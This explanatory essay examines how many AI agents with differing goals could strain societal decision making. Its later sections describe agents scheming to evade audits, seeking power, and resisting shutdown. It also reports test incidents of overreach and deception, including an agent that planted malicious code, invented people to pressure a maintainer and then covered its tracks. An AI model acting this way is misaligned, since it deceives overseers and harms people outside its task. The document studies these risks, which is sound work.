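# How a large population of AI agents with differing goals could strain societal decision making

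## AI agents, their goals and how societies decide

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Societal decision making is the process by which a society gathers information, deliberates, makes choices, carries them out and corrects them. People have always done most of this work, through courts, markets, elections, newspapers and offices. Companies now hand some of it to AI agents. They can copy these agents and run them in large numbers, and the agents' goals may differ from those of the people they act for. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance study what happens to collective decisions when many such agents take part.

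### From an instruction to an action

In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person who types "get me a better mobile phone contract" and leaves the rest to an agent. The agent's software sends the request to a model, a trained network that produces text. The software treats part of that text as a command, such as one to fetch a list of contracts from a price-comparison website. It runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next command. By repeating these steps, the agent picks a contract, authorises the switch, cancels the old contract and arranges payment of the cancellation fee from the customer's bank account.

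The customer didn't specify any of those steps or how to weigh price against coverage. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that an agent needs such discretion to be useful, but that this discretion causes trouble when the agent's goals differ from the customer's.

If ten thousand people make the same request on the same evening, the company runs ten thousand instances of one model. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and its own record of what it has seen. All the instances share the same weights, but their records differ. For example, one record may include a customer's overdraft that another lacks. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a person talks to a virtual entity tied to one thread of conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This virtual entity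 is close to an instance as defined here.

Agency is a matter of degree, and researchers have not agreed on how much a system must do on its own to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, includes a system only if it can do most of a task without asking, make at least three tool calls in pursuit of a broadly stated aim, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with vague instructions. A chatbot that only lists phone contracts would fail this test, because the customer still has to do the switching. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) instead describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, including planning, learning and autonomy, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser extent. By that account, even a robot vacuum cleaner has a modest degree of agency.

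### What it means to say that an agent has a goal

Anyone watching the phone agent work would say that it is trying to find a better contract. Korinek and Balwit defend this way of talking as useful. A driver who sees someone walk straight up to a crossing infers that the person means to cross, which is quicker than predicting the person's path from their leg movements. Korinek and Balwit define an agent as anything that people can usefully describe as pursuing goals, which includes firms and governments but rarely rocks. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the name "intentional stance" to the general strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the strategy is practical and implies nothing about the real nature of the system.

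Saying that an AI agent has a goal means that its behaviour follows a stable pattern, which can be used to predict what it will do next. This does not settle whether the agent is conscious or wants things as people do, but the practical effects can be the same in either case. For example, a bank that loses money to an agent's purchases loses the same amount whether or not the agent is conscious.

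In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a stated goal describes an agent's behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Rotating the map, mirroring it or swapping start and finish made no statistically significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if "reach the goal square" describes its behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and got through in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from the stated goal alone would nearly always have been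 right, but their errors would have followed a consistent pattern.

Results from one toy maze and one fairly small model are weak evidence about agents that run a purchasing department. Arghal and colleagues themselves write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or behave well because good behaviour happens to serve some other goal. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system. I think this objection matters little for situations like those already observed, since a reliable pattern of behaviour is worth knowing about, whatever we call it.

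Uncertainty about an AI agent's goal is a bigger problem when an institution has to rely on the agent in untested circumstances, because two accounts of the goal can fit all the agent's past behaviour and still predict different actions in the next case.

For now, people set most of AI agents' end goals. Chai and Railton, in a July 2026 update to their paper, describe agents as largely free to choose sub-goals and plans but dependent on their operators for end goals. An agent's goals can still differ from human ones in several ways, from a badly chosen measure of success to deliberate concealment.

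### Aligned with whom

An agent is aligned with someone when its goals are consistent with that person's goals, so calling an agent "aligned" means little unless we say with whom. A phone customer wants a good contract, but the agent's developer may earn a commission on only some contracts. Gabriel and colleagues note that the developer is always a third party to the relationship between user and agent, with goals that may or may not match the user's.

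Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An agent is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, even if this harms others. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, counting everyone it affects. They give two hypothetical examples. Ted wants a system that screens job applicants without racial bias, so he deletes race from the training data, but the system picks up the same bias through names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment because the system doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network, as he intended, but political polarisation rises steeply and he changes nothing. This is a failure of social alignment, even though the system is directly aligned with Mark.

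Ted's problem is partly technical, but Mark's is harder to classify because the people affected by a social network disagree about what they want from it. Korinek and Balwit use a social welfare function as their benchmark, a formula from economics that combines everyone's well-being into one ranking of outcomes. They concede that no one can reach that ideal in practice. A society can manage only a partial ranking, in which some outcomes are plainly better than others and many are left unranked. They look to norms, laws and markets to align AI systems with this ranking, so social alignment depends on institutions that work. If AI agents weaken those institutions, a society also loses its means of deciding what its agents ought to do.

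### The five functions of societal decision making

Suppose a town's old pipes are leaching lead into the drinking water. The town is *gathering information* when a laboratory tests water samples and doctors report what they find in children's blood. It is *deliberating* when residents, engineers and the town treasurer argue, at a hearing and in the local paper, over whether to replace the pipes or treat the water. It is *choosing* when the council votes, and *carrying out* the choice when contractors dig up the streets and the finance office pays them. It is *correcting* mistakes when, a year later, an auditor finds that the contractors skipped a district, a court orders them to finish, and voters at the next election remove the councillors who ignored the problem.

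Markets perform the same functions without a vote. Prices collect information about scarcity, analysts dispute what a company is worth, buyers choose, suppliers deliver, and losses drive out firms that guessed wrong.

The functions depend on one another. A council with false test results can debate well and still choose badly. Correction differs from the other four functions because it catches their mistakes, but it too needs accurate information, as well as an office with the power to act on it. An AI agent could take part at any stage of the town's story, whether by analysing the samples, writing letters to the paper, briefing councillors, paying the contractors or auditing the accounts.

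### From one machine to many agents

Early writing on dangerous AI was mostly about a single machine. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help with most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described how one system might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. Bostrom also discussed a collective superintelligence made of many lesser minds, but the single machine became the standard picture.

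Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that picture was probably wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a slow failure spread across many systems. He argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue what we can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than what we care about, such as fewer crimes. Firms, police forces and legislatures would adopt such measures and patch them as they failed, until the patching became too complicated for people. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. Christiano also described a faster danger, in which training might produce systems that seek influence. These would score well, since scoring well is a good way to get influence, and a shock could then make many of them fail together. He said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, and that gradual training might shape decent behaviour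 before a system became capable enough to game the test.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) restated the older worry as the "second species" argument. On this argument, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large, long-term goals, because many kinds of training reward the pursuit of goals and some goals will grow in scope. By default the goals will be misaligned with what people want, since human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. Humanity could then lose control of its future, much as other species lost control of theirs to humans. AI Impacts, a research group, records the objection that humans may owe their dominance less to individual brains than to communication and stored culture. This objection weakens the case for fearing a single clever machine, but it applies much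 less to a large number of agents that can pass on what they learn.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, focused on processes rather than agents. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) contains stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. The cause is a process, such as a war or an economy, that continues in much the same way whichever agents fill the roles. Critics asked at what point an automated firm that truly serves its shareholders would spend its resources against their interests. Critch's answer relies on competitive pressure to produce, and it depends largely on whether owners who see the danger can hold back and still compete.

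### What agents do in 2026

According to Staufer and colleagues, by 2025 AI agents had contributed to research in fields from chemistry to astronomy and had begun to write papers that passed peer review. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion lasted for days.

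Figures on everyday use are weaker. Staufer and colleagues cite a June and July 2025 survey of 1,993 companies by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 62 per cent said they were at least experimenting with AI agents. The figure is more than a year old, and it counts a firm running one small trial the same as a firm that has handed its customer service over to agents. Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

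The index's data on the products is firmer than the survey's data on customers. The index covers 30 agents, 24 of which appeared or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 and 2025. Thirteen automate business tasks, twelve are chat applications with tools, and five work mainly through a browser or directly on a person's device. Developers published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four, and most of the agents do not by default tell the people they deal with that they are AI. Nearly all 30 run on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

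## What makes many AI agents a population

A population of AI agents is the set of agents running in a society at one time. Its size and typical behaviour can change. The agents may work together or act independently, just as birds in a population may flock or scatter. AI agents multiply, work and disappear in ways that neither people nor earlier machines do.

### Copying, speed and replacement

A company that needs another AI agent can start another instance of an existing model, often without a second copy of the weights, whereas a town that needs another water inspector has to find a trained adult who wants the job. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model whose trillion weights take up about 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 chips reads the weights from memory and applies them to many users' records together.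 Epoch AI calculates that one rack could serve about 870 users at once before adding more users stopped raising its total output.

Factories can also make thousands of identical looms, but each loom takes materials and labour and can only weave. An operator can move an AI agent from phone contracts to water samples by changing the text of its instructions. Use can therefore grow very quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher at the company used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. That figure reflects the amount of text processed rather than the number of agents, but its growth is still far faster than that of the human population, which grows by about 1 per cent a year.

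Agents also work fast. Models read and write in tokens, chunks of text averaging about three quarters of a word. A person reads about 250 words a minute, or roughly 6 tokens a second, according to *Why we need more compute for inference*, so an agent that produces 50 tokens a second writes about eight times as fast as a person can read. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a future model that takes in information and acts at 10 to 100 times human speed, although he allows that slow software or the physical world may limit its speed.

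People also slow agents down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that 80 per cent of the delays in sessions with Claude models at Anthropic come from agents waiting for human input. A firm that wants its agents to work at full speed therefore has a reason to let them go ahead without asking.

An instance of an AI agent can stop existing as soon as its task ends. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models, and together they connect the house to nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. When the FBI calls three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that approved one of the connections.

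A developer can replace a whole generation of agents in a day by changing the model behind its service, whereas human generations overlap for decades and the old teach the young. The agents keep their memory files and tools but run on new weights, so they may treat the same case differently from the day before. The update reaches every instance at once, whether it repairs a fault or introduces one. Customers can delay the change only if the developer keeps offering the old version.

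### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they coordinated. He reasoned that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the hardware to run a great many copies.

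Karnofsky took his framework from researcher Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing such a system might need. He assumed that the system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He estimated that this many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to fit more copies onto it, which might take their number into the billions.

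The 300 million years measure total work, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how powerful the computers are. If training took a year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies at once. If training took three months, the computers would have to be four times as powerful, and they could run about 1.2 billion.

The division is sound, but the inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. He also notes that a later arrival date would make the numbers larger, which implies that an earlier one would make them smaller. If the training run used a thousandth of the computing he assumes, and each copy needed a tenth as much to run, the same computing would support about three million years of work. Amodei's forecast is similar in scale. He expects that the resources used to train a model could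 run millions of instances of it, given the computing clusters projected for about 2027.

Karnofsky's conclusion also requires the copies to coordinate against people, an assumption he makes at the outset and whose defense he leaves to other posts. Some critics say that people could switch off the servers. He answers that AI systems could recruit human allies to rent other servers, or make it look as if they were still doing their ordinary work. Other critics expect rival companies and governments to keep one another's AI systems in check. He answers that if the AIs side with one another, only their total strength against humans matters. Without coordination, neither reply shows that AIs could defeat humanity. His estimate of the number of copies doesn't depend on coordination, though, and even hundreds of millions of uncoordinated agents could send public offices more letters than their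 staff could read.

### A simple estimate

A short formula gives the number of instances that a given stock of chips can run:

instances = usable operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters. The factor of 2 is there because each active weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token.

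Suppose operators have a million chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and use 10 per cent of that capacity. They then have 10^20 usable operations a second. A model with 10^11 active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs 10^13 operations a second, so the chips could run 10 million instances at once. Changing any of these assumptions would change the estimate.

| Change to the example | Instances |
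|---|---|
| None | 10 million |
| 10 million chips instead of 1 million | 100 million |
| 30 per cent of capacity used instead of 10 | 30 million |
| 32 billion active parameters, as in Kimi K2.6 | about 31 million |
| A trillion active parameters | 1 million |
| 10 tokens a second instead of 50 | 50 million |
| 500 tokens a second instead of 50 | 1 million |

The last two rows show that an operator can run fewer instances to make each one faster. The chips in the example produce a total of 500 million tokens a second, whether they run ten million instances or one million that are each ten times as fast.

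The formula leaves out the text an agent reads, which can be far longer than what it writes. Epoch AI assumes that coding agents read 25,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write. If the chips had to process all that text from scratch, at the same 10 per cent of capacity, the number of instances would fall from 10 million to fewer than 400,000. The real reduction is smaller, because chips process input in parallel, which uses their capacity better, and operators can store the results for text an agent has already read.

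Epoch AI's fuller model accounts for the time chips spend reading input and moving data in and out of memory, as well as losses measured in real systems. It covers about 3.4 million Nvidia chips, some 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, enough for 10 million to 400 million instances writing 50 tokens a second each. The low figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of input and the high one for requests with 8,000. Agents on long tasks build up long records, so the low figure is a better estimate for them.

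Companies have reported running far fewer agents. Anthropic published some figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company's main internal platform had about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any given moment in August. On the assumptions of the simple example, 30,000 instances need only about 3,000 chips. The agent count leaves out agents run by Anthropic's customers, so it is a minimum for one company and is little help in estimating the total.

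Even 30,000 agents are too many for people to watch. Automated monitors checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to human staff, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

One instance doesn't necessarily do the work of one person. OpenAI estimates that its agents, working alone, complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of tasks that involve writing the code that serves models to users. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out that the number of tokens needed for a useful piece of work is also poorly known. Ten million instances might therefore replace millions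 of people in one occupation and hardly any in another.

Computing power limits how many agents can run. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes developers' complaints about caps on their use of AI services, while the chipmaker TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion in a year on new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run models grows 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold, and it expects the price of using large models to rise. But 3.4-fold annual growth would turn 10 million instances into more than 110 million within two years, and people priced out of the largest models can move to smaller ones, which need less computing per instance. A shortage is therefore likely to slow the population's growth and favour those who can pay, but it won't keep the numbers small for long.

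### Companies and states as a precedent

Societies already live with powerful non-human actors. Companies and governments pursue goals, outlast their members and command more resources than any individual, and courts have long experience of holding them to account. Arbel and colleagues rely on that experience when they propose a new kind of corporation, owned by people and run by AI agents, to give the agents a legal identity.

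Companies and states are a useful precedent, but they have so far had to act through people. A company that wants a thousand more employees has to find, train and pay them, and any of them may refuse an order or talk to a newspaper. With AI agents, it can add a thousand workers in the morning and shut them all down by evening. Unlike a company with a registered name and address, an agent may also leave nothing behind that an investigator could question. Because companies and governments are among the main users of agents, agents extend the reach of existing non-human actors as well as adding to their number.

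### One actor or a thousand

Suppose a thousand building firms compete for a town's contract to replace its lead pipes. Each firm has an AI agent prepare its bid, and all the agents are instances of the same model. The town is dealing with one actor if we count models, or a thousand if we count agents.

If we count agents by their weights, the thousand agents are one, because they all run the same model. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo counts this way in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He imagines up to five companies that each run a million copies of one to three leading models, and says "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything. This is the right way to count when considering faults that the copies inherit from their model. If the model tends to underestimate the cost of digging up a road, all thousand bids may be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.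 But this count leaves out the fact that each agent is trying to beat the other 999.

Counting by instance gives at least a thousand, and the number can jump within minutes. Arbel and colleagues cite the developer of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the model in Epoch AI's estimate, as saying that Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents. If every firm's agent directed that many, about 100,000 instances would be working on the contract. That number matters to whoever supplies the chips, or to a town clerk who has to answer all their queries. But it is a poor measure of how many different interests are involved, because all of a firm's instances are working on the same bid.

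The third way is to count lasting systems, each consisting of an agent and the memory, tools and accounts that stay in place while instances come and go. One firm's system might hold its price list, its past bids and its login for the town's procurement website. It could use hundreds of instances in a month and continue after a model update. This count gives a thousand, and it fits the way people usually assign trust and blame, since they can ask a firm what its system did last week. The count becomes unclear when two systems share a memory or one splits into several.

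For most of the town's purposes, it is better to count a thousand agents, because the bidders want different outcomes. But Arbel and colleagues warn that no model, instance or conversation reliably corresponds to a single set of goals. Copies may share all their goals or compete with one another, so the count depends on where their goals come from.

One way to find out would be to swap the instructions and memories of two rival agents. If each then worked as hard for its new firm as it had for the old one, the goals would come from the firms, and the town would be dealing with a thousand actors that reason alike. But if both agents, before and after the swap, included in their bids a costly AI monitoring system that neither firm had asked for, that goal would come from the weights. All the other bids would probably include the system too, even if the agents had never exchanged a message.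 The town would then have a thousand agents that compete on price but are much closer to a single actor on monitoring.

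## How an agent's goals can differ from human goals

Suppose a city gives an AI agent control of its $40 million annual housing budget to repair council flats, top up poor tenants' rents and find places for homeless families. The agent's goals could differ from human goals through reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation or scheming, all failures of direct alignment. The agent could also be socially misaligned, serving the city at other people's expense.

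Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps. The operator has to work out what it wants, convey this to the agent, and rely on the agent to turn it into the right actions. The city could go wrong at any step.

### Four ways to mismanage a housing budget

An agent reward hacks when it scores well on the measure its developer trains or tests it with, but doesn't do what the developer intended. Suppose the developer trained the housing agent on simulated cities and rewarded it for shortening the average wait for a home. The agent learned to do this by striking families off the list for small errors in their forms, and now does the same in the real city. The council sees the average fall and is satisfied. The families notice the problem first, followed by the caseworkers and charities they turn to for help. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, relates reward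 hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that an indicator becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A familiar example is teachers drilling pupils for an exam instead of teaching them the subject.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the measure is good. The agent learns a goal that fits its training situations but differs from the intended one in new situations. Suppose the developer had instead rewarded the agent for the number of families still well housed a year later, but private rents were low in every simulated city. "House families well" and "move families into private flats" would have led to the same decisions, so the agent could have learned either goal. If it learned the second, it would keep renting private flats after rents in the real city doubled, even while council flats that needed only cheap repairs stood empty. No test in a city with low rents would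 have revealed the problem, and the budget office would notice it when the money ran out in October.

An investigator can tell these two failures apart by scoring the agent's behavior in the real city on the measure used in its training. The agent that strikes families off the list still scores high because the average wait is short, while the agent that overpays for private flats scores low because it houses fewer families than it could.

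A scheming agent hides its aims from its overseers so that it can pursue them later. Suppose training has left the housing agent with the aim of keeping as much of the budget as possible under its own control. It follows the council's priorities while auditors check every payment. Once it has good evidence that the council has dropped the checks as a waste of money, it signs ten-year contracts that would be very expensive to run without it. The test for scheming is whether the agent's behaviour depends on who is watching. An agent with a misgeneralised goal, by contrast, overpays for private flats whether or not anyone checks, and people can see why from its records. Unannounced audits might catch a scheming agent, but only if it can't tell when they are taking place. Otherwise people might notice nothing until the council tried to cancel a contract.

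Social misalignment can occur without any fault in the agent. Suppose the council wants to cut the city's costs, and the agent does so by placing homeless families in cheap hotels in a neighbouring town, whose schools and clinics have to take them in without extra funding. An investigator could identify this kind of misalignment by showing the council everything the agent has done and why. The council would probably object to the doctored waiting list, the overpriced flats and the ten-year contracts, but it might well approve of the hotels. The neighbouring town's residents would notice the problem at once, but they can't vote the council out, so the council has little reason to change the agent.

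One agent can combine several of these failures. For example, the agent that strikes families off the list might also write a misleading report about it. The report is deceptive, but it doesn't establish that the agent is scheming, because the agent may only be covering up a shortcut in this task, with no hidden aim to pursue in later ones. Much of the evidence from real agents is ambiguous in this way.

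### Why almost any goal could lead an agent to seek power

The scheming agent in the example had an odd goal, control of the budget for its own sake. Omohundro's argument about self-protection and resources, now known as the argument from instrumental convergence, implies that an agent with an ordinary goal could seek control too. An agent that only wants to shorten the waiting list could house more families with $50 million than with $40 million, and it could house none if the council switched it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

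1. A capable agent has final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, and it chooses the actions that best serve them.
2. Power helps with most final goals. Money, information and staying in operation all add to an agent's power.
3. Most capable agents will therefore seek power by default.
4. Developers can't be very confident, before they release an agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it. Being intelligent doesn't commit an agent to any particular final goals (philosophers call this the "orthogonality thesis"), and it is hard to give an agent the goals one wants.
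5. An agent with superhuman abilities that seeks power could cause a catastrophe, for example by taking control away from people.

If all five premises are true, building such agents is very dangerous. Tarsney examines whether the first two support the third. He imagines an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals and treats them as random. The agent assigns each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The observer has no reason to expect the agent to value one outcome more than another, and can rule out only that it values all outcomes equally. The agent picks whichever option has the highest expected value, the average value of the option's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent's power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about.

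Suppose option A lets the agent bring about everything option B does and more. A is then at least as good as B for any goals the agent might have and better for some, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A. If A extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, because it can always shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get A. Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that no longer exists has only one probability distribution over outcomes open to it, which is whatever happens without it. An agent that keeps running could usually get the same result by doing nothing, so it has at least as much power.

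But real options are rarely related in this way, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose the city will pick one of four building sites at random, and the housing agent can have one of two powers. It can veto one site, leaving the other three with a one-in-three chance each, or raise one site's chance to one half, leaving the others with one in six each. An agent that is happy with any site except the flood plain will prefer the veto, because the other power would leave a one-in-six chance of building there. An agent that cares only about the site next to the station will prefer to raise that site's chance to one half, since the veto would raise it only to one third. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals can't predict which power it will choose, or even say which is greater. This is the four-outcome case of a proof by Tarsney that no complete ranking of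 situations by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

The argument is more useful for predicting the behavior of an agent that has a real chance of near-total control, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best. Tarsney concludes that the argument may be of relatively little predictive use in a world with many powerful actors, where a bid for power is risky and may mean losing other things the agent wants. Most members of a population of AI agents would be in this second situation unless they joined forces.

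An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. In Tarsney's example, everyone in a group ordering pizza is so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. But when the parties want different things and won't give way, as in a dispute over a housing budget, one party's gain in power is at least partly another's loss.

Tarsney doesn't defend the fourth and fifth premises, and he is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves. Developers don't pick an agent's goals at random, and he accepts that training may produce agents that are predictably reluctant to seek power. His result is best read as a reason to check each new agent for power seeking, since it doesn't establish how often developers will find it.

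### Whether language models have one overriding goal

Heylighen rejects the argument at a much earlier step, the idea that language models have goals of their own. Living things pursue their survival because natural selection removed those that didn't, but language models have no such history. A language model produces text for other people's use and, in his view, takes its goals from their prompts, so it has no drive to protect itself or dominate anyone. He also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to these models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from their training texts and need those values to judge what is relevant to a request. Finally, he argues that no physical computer could calculate a complete utility function for the real world, because there are too many combinations to evaluate. If so, no agent can be the perfect maximiser that the argument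 for instrumental convergence seems to require.

Heylighen is probably right that language models have no evolved urge to survive. But the argument for instrumental convergence doesn't need one, because an agent prompted to shorten the waiting list already has a reason to keep running until it has done so. His point about computation is a stronger objection to Tarsney's mathematics, which assumes an agent that maximises expected value. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and doubts one common defence of it. Still, an agent doesn't have to evaluate every possible future to work out that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against an agent that directs everything it does toward one goal than against one that grabs resources or avoids interruption for the length of a task.

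There is also experimental evidence that models often fail without pursuing any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. If the housing agent assesses the same family thirty times and wrongly refuses help every time, its error is all bias, and it looks like the agent is pursuing a wrong goal. If it refuses help on some attempts, offers a flat in another city on others and doubles the rent support on the rest, most of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A share of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a share of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent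 direction.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even between long and short attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, a trend the researchers describe as noisy. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

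These results weaken the case for expecting one overriding goal, but they come from models released in 2025, on tasks with known correct answers. Bias can also do harm even when variance makes up most of the error, especially in a population. Suppose 10,000 instances each set one family's rent support, on average $50 too low, with random errors of around $500 in either direction. The random errors largely cancel out in the city's accounts, but the $50 shortfall adds up to about $500,000 withheld from tenants. The random errors still hurt individual families, and other instances' errors can't offset a single disastrous action.

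### What tests on single agents have found

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, drew 18 of them from its own tests of what agents can do, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. It left out tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour, and it believes that most of the public cases occurred during real use. METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection). Twenty-five incidents involved some of both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught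 all the incidents.

The collection shows that agents do these things even when no researcher has designed a test to provoke them, but it can't show how often. METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 cases come from reports Anthropic published about its own models, so a company that discloses more will appear to have more problems.

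Each incident also took place within one task, and it isn't clear from the collection whether the agent had a goal that would persist beyond that task. METR treats that as an open question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to look for the "motives" behind serious incidents, for instance by removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

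The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

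AISI had made such behaviour easier by allowing internet access, switching off the developers' filters against misuse and, in some runs, setting the task up wrongly, so that the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the intended limits. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent trying to complete its task. If that is right, the deception was a means of completing the task, and the incident is not evidence of a lasting hidden aim.

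One possible explanation for Mythos 5's attack is that it took the maintainer for a character in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this in simulations that couldn't affect anyone real. The researchers edited the agent's summary of its work so far, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered, when asked directly, that the attack was harmful and outside its task. But when the researchers let it carry on working, it continued the attack in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

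Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where they said, if asked, that it would harm a real person. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three models, including Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models gave for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them most. Järviniemi and colleagues describe these arguments as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks.

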